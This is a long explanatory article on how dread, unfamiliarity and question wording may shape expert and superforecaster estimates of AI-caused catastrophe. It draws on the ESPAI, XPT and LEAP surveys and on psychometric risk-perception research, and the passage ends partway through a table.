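# Dread, unfamiliarity and question wording in expert estimates of AI catastrophe

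## Who has been asked about AI catastrophe, and how far apart their answers are

Expert estimates of AI catastrophe come from asking people with relevant knowledge or skill how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. AI researchers have answered such questions in large surveys since 2016. Superforecasters, people who made very accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, have done so since 2022.

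In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Individual answers differed much more than the two medians, ranging from at or near zero to above one in three.

These people's answers may differ because they believe different things about AI. Psychologists have also long found that people judge hazards partly by how dreadful, unfamiliar and uncontrollable they seem, and survey researchers have found that a question's wording can change the probability people give. An AI that escapes human control and kills everyone sounds extremely dreadful and unfamiliar. So part of an estimate like 3% might come from the feeling the question evokes or from its wording, and readers would learn little about AI from that part. Estimating its size requires knowing who answered and what they were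 asked.

### Asking for a probability when there is nothing to count

Actuaries estimate the chance of a house fire from how often houses have burned. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened and the technology keeps changing. Forecasting studies usually define such a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a few years. A short record without one is compatible with an annual risk of one in a million or of several percent. Comparison with similar cases helps only a little, because people disagree about which cases are similar.

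Where data are too few to calculate probabilities, researchers can use expert elicitation, which means asking knowledgeable people for estimates by a set procedure. The procedure can be a single questionnaire, a tournament with prizes, or a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts, who judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to lead to outcomes that the study classed as catastrophic.

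Experts' estimates are easiest to trust when someone can check them later. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a thousand days can check whether it rained on about 700 of them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risk lacks such feedback, and that good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are also hard to find. The medians below therefore measure opinion, and nobody can yet determine how close that opinion is to the truth.

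### Three studies

The study with the most specialists is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. A specialist here is anyone the organisers picked for knowledge of AI or another risk, regardless of forecasting record; most of the studies say "expert". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. Each respondent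 also saw one of three differently worded questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. Two random subsets of the same 2,778 people should hold the same beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance allows, the difference in the questions must have caused it.

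Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (Grace, 2025) still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the AI Impacts blog listed no newer post as of May 2026. The figures from autumn 2023 seem to be the latest available outside the project.

The second study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), compared specialists with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Descriptions of the tournament differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89. The superforecasters must have been the larger group, because Grace and colleagues report that 88 of them gave a forecast for AI extinction. The other 80 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

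XPT participants did much more than fill in a questionnaire. Over four months, they made individual forecasts, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and argued. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Waiting until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts is impractical, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

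Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 2.13% for AI catastrophe by 2100. AI specialists gave 3% and 12%. These medians are less precise than their decimals suggest. Only about thirty AI specialists answered, and the 95% confidence interval for their extinction median, quoted by Grace and colleagues, runs from 0.49% to 10%. It overlaps slightly with the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The direction of the gap looks more certain than its size, because the other specialists also gave higher medians than the superforecasters. Nuclear and biorisk specialists gave AI extinction a median of 2%, with an interval from 1% to about 4%, and general existential risk specialists gave 4.75%.

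The nuclear and biorisk experts had no special knowledge of AI, yet their estimate was much closer to the AI specialists' than to the superforecasters'. Technical knowledge of AI therefore probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the groups.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The results so far therefore give no strong reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

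The same institute runs the third study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that began in the summer of 2025 and will last three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 specialists, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew 277 specialists, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of those specialists, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 60 were economists, 57 worked in industry and only 63 were computer scientists. LEAP's "median expert" therefore represents a different group from ESPAI's, whose respondents had all recently published AI research.

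### The forecasts of 2026

The newest figures come from LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports specialists' median estimates under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median specialist put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates if it is rapid.

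Participants also forecast catastrophe from any cause. Given rapid progress, the specialists' median forecast for 2100 was 15%. The median specialist attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI given rapid progress, and about 30% given slow progress.

Respondents also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, the median specialist 62%, and the median member of the public 35%, which reverses the usual order. Superforecasters evidently do not give low probabilities to every bad outcome involving AI. Their high estimate here is compatible with low estimates for catastrophe, because accidents that kill 50 people have plenty of precedents in other technologies, and someone can think one nearly certain while thinking the death of 800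 million people very unlikely.

The two groups have also moved closer in what they expect from the technology. In the previous wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. (LEAP defines this roughly as an affordable system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work.) Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the specialists' was 2050. Since the first wave, superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's overall importance by 2040 about twice as much as specialists had. The 2022 medians date from before ChatGPT, and part of the disagreement they show may since have disappeared.

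### Comparing gaps with odds ratios

Subtracting one percentage from another is a poor way to compare gaps like these. Estimates of 0.38% and 3% are 2.6 percentage points apart, and estimates of 5% and 10% are 5 points apart, yet the first pair disagrees more because 3% is about eight times 0.38%, while 10% is only twice 5%.

The odds ratio handles this better. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1−*p*), and the odds ratio of two estimates is the odds of one divided by the odds of the other. For the XPT medians:

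- 3% gives odds of 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309
- 0.38% gives odds of 0.0038/0.9962 = 0.0038
- the odds ratio is 0.0309/0.0038, or about 8.1

The same calculation for 10% and 5% gives 0.111/0.0526, or about 2.1. When probabilities are small, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two percentages, but the two differ more when probabilities are larger. For 70% and 62%, the ratio of the percentages is 1.13, while the ratio of the chances that the event does not happen, 38% to 30%, is 1.27. The odds ratio is 1.43 whether we compare the odds of the event happening or of it not happening.

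The gap between these estimates can also be expressed as strength of evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is eight times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not multiplies the odds by eight. A superforecaster at 0.38% would need evidence about that strong to reach 3%.

| Question | Median superforecaster | Median specialist | Odds ratio, specialist to superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
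| Extinction from AI by 2100 (XPT, 2022) | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 (XPT, 2022) | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 (XPT, 2022) | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 (XPT, 2022) | 9% | 20% | 2.5 |
| AI incident with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (LEAP, 2026) | 70% | 62% | 0.7 |

The any-cause medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They cover all the specialists, while the two AI rows cover only AI specialists, so the rows are roughly comparable at best. But the groups were much closer on catastrophe in general than on AI catastrophe, which fits Karger and colleagues' finding that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. If specialists simply gave higher numbers to everything frightening, the ratios would probably be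 more alike.

The LEAP scenarios can go on the same scale. Moving from slow to rapid progress takes the median specialist from 2% to 10%, an odds ratio of 5.4. So a change in what people assume about AI shifts their estimate of catastrophe nearly as far as the gap between the two groups in 2022. This suggests that beliefs about AI could account for a gap of that size, although it doesn't show that they did. (A description of machines that outdo the best humans at everything may also be more frightening to read than a description of a helpful assistant.)

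### The spread inside each group

An odds ratio of 8 between medians is small compared with the differences between individuals. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools superforecasters' and specialists' XPT forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and converts them to annual risks. When those are converted back to risks over the whole period, the 5th percentile is about 0.0001% and the 95th is 37%, an odds ratio of roughly 600,000. The calculation leaves out seven people who answered zero, six of them superforecasters.

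Some of this spread probably comes from how people write very small numbers. The lowest answer above zero is about one in 100 billion, and it's hard to believe that anyone reasoning about AI distinguishes that from one in 100 million. But the upper half of the distribution is also wide, running from about 1% at the pooled median to 37% at the 95th percentile, and people use numbers of that size in ordinary life.

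ESPAI shows a similar pattern. The median answer to the plainest of its three extinction questions was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). One respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 25%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variance in the specialists' LEAP forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to the uncertainty that each person expresses.

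When answers are this skewed, the mean is much higher than the median. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%, because answers can't go below zero but can go far above the median. The plainest ESPAI extinction question had this same median and mean. In the XPT data, the mean annual risk was about nine times the median. If one journalist quotes the mean and another quotes the median, their numbers for the same survey can therefore differ about as much as those of superforecasters and specialists.

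The mean is also more sensitive than the median to extreme answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean ESPAI estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%, so the change came mostly from fewer or less extreme high answers. Similarly, if a frightening question raised the estimates of one in ten respondents from 20% to 60% and didn't affect the rest, the mean would rise by four points and the median wouldn't change. A steady median is therefore weak evidence that feelings have no effect.

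### What goes into a reported number

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep the possible influences apart. Take the logarithm of the odds a person reports, so that influences which multiply the odds become amounts to add up. Then:

*reported log-odds = belief + shift from feeling + shift from wording + noise*

Belief is what the person would report based only on their views about AI. The shift from feeling is how much dread or unfamiliarity raises or lowers that answer, and the shift from wording is how much the question's phrasing and answer format do. Noise covers misreadings, rounding to the nearest 5%, and answers the person would not repeat a week later. It tends to cancel out in a group of thousands, but much less so in a group of thirty.

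The accounting is a simplification. People who have never thought about the question may have no settled belief until somebody asks. Feeling and belief also influence each other, since a person may dread AI because they have concluded it is dangerous. But the accounting does show something about gaps between groups that is easy to miss.

If dread triples the odds that everyone gives for AI catastrophe, then without it the XPT specialists would have said about 1% instead of 3%, and the superforecasters about 0.13% instead of 0.38%. Both published estimates would be badly inflated, but the odds ratio between them would still be 8.1, because a shift that acts equally on both groups cancels when they are compared. The effect of wording also cancels when both groups answered the same question, as they did in the XPT.

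Feelings or question wording can create a gap between such groups only if they affect one group more than the other. If dread tripled the specialists' odds but raised the superforecasters' by only half, that difference would account for a factor of 2 in the roughly eightfold gap, leaving a factor of about 4 for belief and noise. To explain the whole gap, dread would have to multiply the specialists' odds by eight times as much as the superforecasters'.

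Comparisons across studies are less controlled. ESPAI's 5% and the XPT's 0.38% come from different people, asked in different years about different events with different time limits, and the wording could create a gap even between two groups of identical people. When a single survey randomly assigns people to different wordings, the groups' beliefs differ only by chance, so the experiment can measure how far wording moves an answer. Showing that wording moves specialists further than superforecasters would require running the same experiment on both.

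## How risk researchers measure dread and unfamiliarity

To estimate how much feelings shift an answer, researchers first need to measure how dreadful and unfamiliar a hazard seems. Most current measures are based on a questionnaire that psychologists in Oregon gave to members of a civic group in the 1970s.

The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data to estimate how much risk people accept in return for a technology's benefits. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly in *How safe is safe enough?* Their approach grew into the psychometric paradigm, a research programme in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for a few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

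### From ratings to a map

The 76 participants in *How safe is safe enough?* came from the League of Women Voters and judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber replicated the study in 2013, giving nearly identical tasks to 75 Americans from an online labour market (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

In the first part of the questionnaire, one group of participants ranked the 30 hazards by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky hazard a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a hazard that seemed twice as risky got 20. Another group did the same for benefits and ignored the risks. All participants then said whether the present risk of each hazard was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the hazard would have to be.

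Finally, everybody rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. These are the 2013 averages for a familiar hazard and for nuclear power:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Bicycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Immediate to delayed harm | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Known to unknown, for the people exposed | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 5.4 | 2.2 |
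| New to old | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Calm to dread | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 3.4 | 5.7 |

Of all 30 hazards, nuclear power had the highest average for dread and the lowest for control. Bicycles had the lowest average for dread.

For the dread question in this questionnaire, respondents rate whether people have learned to live with the risk and can think about it fairly calmly, or dread it at gut level. They are rating people's reactions rather than their own feelings, so someone who isn't frightened of nuclear power at all could reasonably give it a 7.

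The researchers then averaged the participants' ratings for each hazard on each scale. In 2013 this reduced about 20,000 answers to a table of 270 numbers. Averaging also removed any record of who disagreed with whom, which later became the main objection to the method.

The nine columns of that table overlap a lot. Hazards with a high average for dread also tended to have high averages for killing many people at once (a correlation of 0.68) and for being fatal (0.75). Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine columns with a smaller number. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between hazards as possible, and then a further weighted sum, uncorrelated with the one before, that captures as much as possible of what is left. Each weighted sum is a factor, and the correlation between a scale and a factor is the scale's loading on it. If every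 scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then with two factors:

*hazard's rating on a scale ≈ (loading on dread × hazard's dread score) + (loading on unfamiliarity × hazard's unfamiliarity score)*

In 2013, the calm-to-dread scale had a loading of 0.90 on the dread factor and −0.20 on the unfamiliarity factor. The squares of those loadings are 0.81 and 0.04, so the two factors together accounted for 85% of the variation between hazards on that scale. Across all nine scales, they accounted for 84%, compared with 80% in 1978.

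Researchers choose a name for each factor by looking at which scales have large loadings on it. In 2013, the factor that Fox-Glassman and Weber called dread combined gut-level dread, lack of control, the potential to kill many people at once and, somewhat less strongly, fatal consequences and involuntary exposure. Unfamiliarity, which most researchers call "unknown risk", combined ignorance among the people exposed, newness, poor scientific knowledge and delayed effects.

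Researchers can plot each hazard's two scores on a map with dread on one axis and unfamiliarity on the other. Bicycles are in the corner where both are low. Nuclear power was an outlier on both axes in 1978. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth out of 30 on unfamiliarity but was still extreme on dread, so a hazard can become more familiar without becoming much less dreaded.

The contents of the two dimensions have also changed. In the 1978 data, lack of control loaded mainly on unfamiliarity (0.83) and only weakly on dread (0.24), while the calm-to-dread scale loaded almost equally on both. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) treats lack of control as part of dread, and the 2013 data support that grouping. Because control can go with either dimension, a result about "dread" may partly be a result about control.

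The map also depends on which hazards and scales the researchers choose. When Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, interviewed 131 residents of Norfolk, England, about 13 hazards, they found three factors, and dread correlated with all of them. They warn that 13 hazards are few for an analysis of nine scales. But Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, used 83 environmental hazards and a much longer list of scales, and they found six factors. Dread and unfamiliarity are therefore convenient summaries of how people describe hazards, and other summaries can fit as well. (Later studies have put AI on similar scales.)

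### What the two dimensions predict

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found in 1985 that a hazard's dread and unfamiliarity scores predicted how risky people rated it. By the calculation of Willis and colleagues, the two scores accounted for roughly 50% to 61% of the variation in average rated risk in three groups of laypeople. Fox-Glassman and Weber's figure for 2013 was 60%. (With a single predictor, the percentage of variation accounted for is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49%.)

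Dread predicts rated risk more dependably than unfamiliarity does. In the 1978 data, ratings on the calm-to-dread scale had a correlation of 0.64 with rated risk, and ratings of how likely the consequences were to be fatal had a similar correlation. The correlations for newness (0.05) and control (−0.04) were close to zero, so neither was a useful predictor on its own.

In 2013, less familiar hazards tended to get lower risk ratings. The hazards rated riskiest included handguns, smoking, fire fighting and police work, whose dangers are well known. Willis and colleagues list some earlier studies in which better-understood hazards seemed riskier and others in which they seemed safer.

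One reason may be that people understand questions about knowledge in several ways. In focus groups that followed the Norfolk survey, some participants said that people don't worry about what they don't know. Participants also said that they worried more when they lacked the knowledge to protect themselves, and that governments and companies were hiding the extent of risks from them. Marris and colleagues heard all three ideas in every group and suspect that respondents switched between them from one hazard to the next. An average of such answers is hard to interpret and gives little reason to expect that an unfamiliar hazard will always seem more dangerous.

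The early studies also linked a hazard's position on the map to what people wanted done about it. According to Marris and colleagues' summary, people rated hazards that were low on both dimensions, such as cars and downhill skiing, as low in risk and had little desire to regulate them further. In the 1978 study, a hazard's average rated risk correlated strongly with how much safer participants wanted it to be (0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups).

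This link was much weaker in the replication, where the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25 and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet participants on average considered their present level of risk about acceptable, so people evidently don't always demand action on the risks they rate highest. In the study of 83 environmental hazards, though, the six factors accounted for 76% of the variation in whether people thought current regulation was too strict or too lax.

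### A risk rating is not a probability

Participants in 2013 gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and bicycles an average of 20. The instructions told them to consider the risk of dying, but a respondent can base a high score on how often accidents happen, how many people the worst one would kill, or how unfair it is to expose people who never agreed to the risk. The scores therefore don't show that participants thought nuclear power was three times as likely to kill someone.

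In the Norfolk survey, Marris and colleagues asked five questions about each hazard: how much risk goes with it, how many people die from it each year, how many it injures or makes ill, how much it harms things other than people, and how acceptable its current risk is. Respondents answered each question on a five-point scale.

Nuclear power had the highest average rating for riskiness of the 13 hazards, at 4.1. On the question about deaths it came eighth, at 2.4, while car driving tied with war for first. Average ratings for riskiness correlated at only 0.33 with those for deaths, which was not statistically significant, and at 0.69 with those for unacceptability. These people knew that cars kill more people than nuclear power stations do, but they used the word "risk" for something broader than the number of deaths.

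Dread can raise a risk rating without changing any belief about what will happen. A forecaster estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has less room to give a higher answer without believing the catastrophe is more likely, because the question names an event and a date. Even if dread predicts ratings of AI's "riskiness", researchers still have to show that it changes these probabilities. A quick bad feeling might change them, but the rating studies can't show that it does.

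In the same survey, average dread had a correlation of 0.60 with the average estimate of yearly deaths, so the hazards that people dreaded more were, on the whole, the ones they thought killed more people. Dread may inflate estimates of deaths, but it may equally be that people sensibly dread things that kill a lot of people.

### Differences between hazards and differences between people

The strong correlations above mostly come from average ratings. In *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches* (1996), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric paradigm's apparent success was a "statistical illusion". When he used nine of the usual scales to predict how individuals rated each of 36 hazards, the scales explained on average only 22% of the differences between people.

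Other researchers got similar results. Marris, Langford and colleagues compared the two kinds of analysis in *Exploring the “Psychometric Paradigm”* (1997). Willis and colleagues report that this study accounted for an average of 24% of the differences between people, ranging from 6% to 41% depending on the hazard. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg added a factor for how unnatural or immoral a risk seems. His four factors together accounted for 28% of the differences between people over nuclear waste and 20% over an accident like Chernobyl.

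The correlation between dread alone and rated risk also drops. When Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reanalysed their 1985 data, it fell from 0.68 across hazard averages to an average of 0.19 between individuals. In the Norfolk survey it fell from 0.64 to an average of 0.38, ranging from 0.14 for war to 0.51 for microwave ovens. Part of the difference between 0.19 and 0.38 may be due to the question, since Marris and colleagues asked people about their own dread.

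Some relationships appeared across hazard averages but not between individuals. Across hazard averages in Norfolk, ignorance among the people exposed had a correlation of −0.91 with estimated injuries, but between individuals there was no significant correlation for any of the 13 hazards.

A small invented example shows how both kinds of result can be true at once. Suppose four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for dread and then for risk:

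| | Bicycles (dread, risk) | Surgery (dread, risk) | Nuclear power (dread, risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Ben | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Cara | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Dan | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

Across the three averages, the correlation between dread and risk is 1. Among the four people's ratings of nuclear power, it is 0. Ann and Ben both dread nuclear power at 7 and rate its risk at 7 and 5 respectively. Cara and Dan both dread it at 5 and also rate its risk at 7 and 5 respectively. Ben therefore dreads nuclear power more than Cara does but thinks it less risky. The correlation between the four people's ratings is also 0 for bicycles and for surgery.

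In this example, all four people rate the hazards they dread more as riskier, so the averages reflect the pattern in each person's ratings. But dread doesn't help to explain why the four disagree about nuclear power.

Willis and colleagues noticed that Sjöberg and other critics had usually changed two things at once. They had stopped averaging over people, which lets in the noise of individual answers, and they had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. To separate the two changes, Willis and colleagues had 30 people rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 scales, and ran the analysis in all four possible ways. The scales accounted for these shares of the variation in overall rated risk:

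| | Comparing hazards | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|
| With averaging | 81% | 66% |
| Without averaging | 62% | 48% |

Without any averaging, the scales still accounted for 62% of the variation in a typical person's ratings across hazards. The figure fell another 14 percentage points, to 48%, for differences between people rating a single hazard. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) applies the same method to ratings from Chile, with very similar results. "Statistical illusion" is therefore too harsh a description of the whole paradigm, because a person's ratings of different hazards follow the scales fairly well, even though the scales are worse at predicting who will disagree with whom.

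The 48% is also well above the 20% to 29% in earlier studies of differences between people. Willis and colleagues suggest that their scales may have been better at distinguishing people with different beliefs, or that their fairly well-educated participants answered more consistently. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) likewise suggests that the classic factors can help explain differences between participants. But the scales behind the 48% covered damage to species and habitats, the look and smell of the environment, and scientific understanding. None measured dread, so the figure doesn't show that dread explains half of any disagreement.

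A superforecaster and a specialist who disagree about AI catastrophe are judging the same hazard, so the relevant correlations are those across individuals. For dread, these are mostly modest. At a correlation of 0.38, someone whose dread is one standard deviation above average will typically rate the risk 0.38 standard deviations above average. Dread alone accounts for about 14% of the variance in people's risk ratings at that correlation, and less than 4% at a correlation of 0.19.

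These numbers could be too low or too high as estimates of dread's effect. A single answer on a five-point scale is a noisy measure of dread, and noise weakens correlations. But the numbers could be inflated because belief can cause dread as well as result from it, and because some people choose high numbers on every scale, which creates a correlation even where dread has no influence.

A low correlation across individuals doesn't rule out a large effect on everybody. If dread raised everyone's estimates by the same amount, the differences between individuals would stay the same, as would the differences between groups. The older studies give some reason to doubt that dread explains most disagreements about a single hazard, but they can't show whether the estimates are too high overall.

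### Do experts rate risks differently?

The best-known comparison between experts and the public also comes from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who gave their rating task to 15 experts and three groups of laypeople. The experts' risk ratings were more closely related to the expected number of deaths than to dread and unfamiliarity. Those two factors accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, compared with 50% to 61% for the lay groups.

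Dread and unfamiliarity summarised the experts' ratings on the nine scales about as well as they summarised the laypeople's, so the result above doesn't necessarily show that experts judge by the facts and the public by its feelings. The experts apparently could tell which hazards were dreadful but didn't count dreadfulness as part of risk. Marris and colleagues interpret the early findings as a difference in what the two groups meant by "risk". Their own respondents, all members of the public, ranked nuclear power first for riskiness but eighth for deaths, so some of the apparent gap between experts and laypeople may come from asking a vague question.

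The sample also included only 15 experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, point out that these experts were a mixed group and that the laypeople were convenience samples. They add that this was the only earlier study to have checked whether experts or laypeople judge the size of risks more accurately. This is too little evidence to support a claim about experts in general.

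Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had by then compared experts with laypeople. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that experts' judgments are more accurate. They say that the early research had weak methods, and that the experts and laypeople in the later studies differed in social and demographic characteristics that correlate with risk ratings, as well as in expertise.

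If the experts in a study are mostly well-educated older men, and such men give lower risk ratings than other people whatever their job, the experts will give lower ratings than the public even if their training has had no effect. A fair test would compare experts with laypeople of similar age, sex and education.

Sjöberg (1998), in *Risk Perception*, nevertheless concluded from a review of research on nuclear waste that experts and the public often have very different views of risk. He also thought that attitudes and moral values mattered more than most theories of perceived risk had allowed. The effect of expertise is hard to isolate here, because engineers who work on waste storage differ from the public in more than knowledge. People who think the waste is very dangerous may avoid such jobs, and those who take them share responsibility for keeping it safe, which could make them reluctant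 to rate the danger highly.

The result from the 15 experts, even if right, may not apply to hazards without a track record. For handguns or bicycles, an expert can look up the number of deaths in published statistics. Wright, Bolger and Rowe reviewed research on expert probabilities in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* and concluded that poor judgments are common where experts lack relevant data or feedback on outcomes. AI specialists who forecast extinction have neither, so the study of 15 experts gives little reason to assume that expertise keeps dread from affecting their estimates.

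It also gives little reason to assume the opposite. Most superforecasters aren't AI specialists, but their forecasting records set them apart from League of Women Voters members or students. None of these rating studies compared subject experts with people who have such records, so they don't show which group's estimates dread would shift more.

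## Where AI falls on these scales

AI was not among the 30 hazards in the original questionnaire, but researchers have since adapted the method to it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany. The peer-reviewed version is *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

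Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, which completed the sentence "In 10 years, AI…" with endings that ranged from driving cars to destroying humanity. Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely, how risky and how beneficial each scenario was, and how positive or negative it seemed overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100. If the options are evenly spaced, they correspond to −100, −60, −20, 20, 60 and 100.

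On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did (25 vs. 13) but less risky (19 vs. 35). They also saw more benefit in them (15 vs. −5) and judged them less negatively overall (−4 vs. −20). All four differences were statistically significant but small.

Experts in the United States are also more optimistic. In surveys from 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues of the Pew Research Center found that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among US adults, 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm. (Someone can expect to benefit personally and still give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction.)

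Expertise may not explain the German gap. The experts had a median age of 36.5 and 78% were men, while the public sample had a median age of 51 and slightly more women than men. The experts also answered in English and the public in German. Rowe and Wright objected to the older comparisons because experts and laypeople differed in much more than expertise, and that objection applies here too. The answers are also fairly old. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) dates them to early 2023, when chatbots had just become front-page news.

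### How much weight each group gives to risk

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit each contribute to a person's overall judgment of AI. Simple correlations can't separate the two because people who see more risk in AI tend to see less benefit, so if they judge AI negatively, the reason could be either or both.

Multiple regression deals with this by comparing people who differ in one rating but not in the other. Each participant contributes three numbers, which are their average ratings for risk, benefit and overall value. The regression then fits this equation to the whole group:

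*overall value = constant + (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit) + error*

The regression sets the constant and the two weights to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The risk weight is the expected difference in overall value between two people who see the same benefit but differ by one point in their risk ratings.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | −0.195 | −0.361 |
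| Benefit weight | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Risk weight as a share of benefit weight | 31% | 51% |
| Variation in overall value accounted for | 55% | 82% |

If two experts see equal benefit in AI but one rates it 20 points riskier, the equation predicts that this expert's overall judgment will be about 4 points lower. For two members of the public, the predicted difference is about 7 points. An extra 20 points of benefit raises the prediction by about 12 points for an expert and 14 for a member of the public. So the experts gave risk about a third of the weight they gave benefit, and the public gave it about half.

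Brauner and colleagues tested for a difference between the groups by adding a term for group membership to a joint regression. This term detects a difference in overall level, not in the weights, so the test is weaker than it looks. But the two risk weights, with standard errors of 0.056 and 0.018, are about 2.8 standard errors apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between them.

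Ratings of risk and benefit were also more strongly correlated among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). A general good or bad feeling about AI could produce a strong negative correlation like the public's, and the experts' answers show less sign of such a feeling.

These weights describe how favourably people judge AI given the risk they see in it, not how probable they think that risk is. An expert can give risk little weight and still think a disaster quite likely. Brauner and colleagues correlated each person's average risk rating with their average likelihood rating, and found 0.21 for the public and a non-significant 0.14 for the experts. These low correlations don't show that perceived risk hardly affects expectations, because the averages mix good scenarios with bad ones. A person who fears AI might think the bad ones likelier and the good ones less likely, which would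 leave their average unchanged.

### One label for very different hazards

The averages over 71 scenarios hide large differences between them:

| In 10 years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
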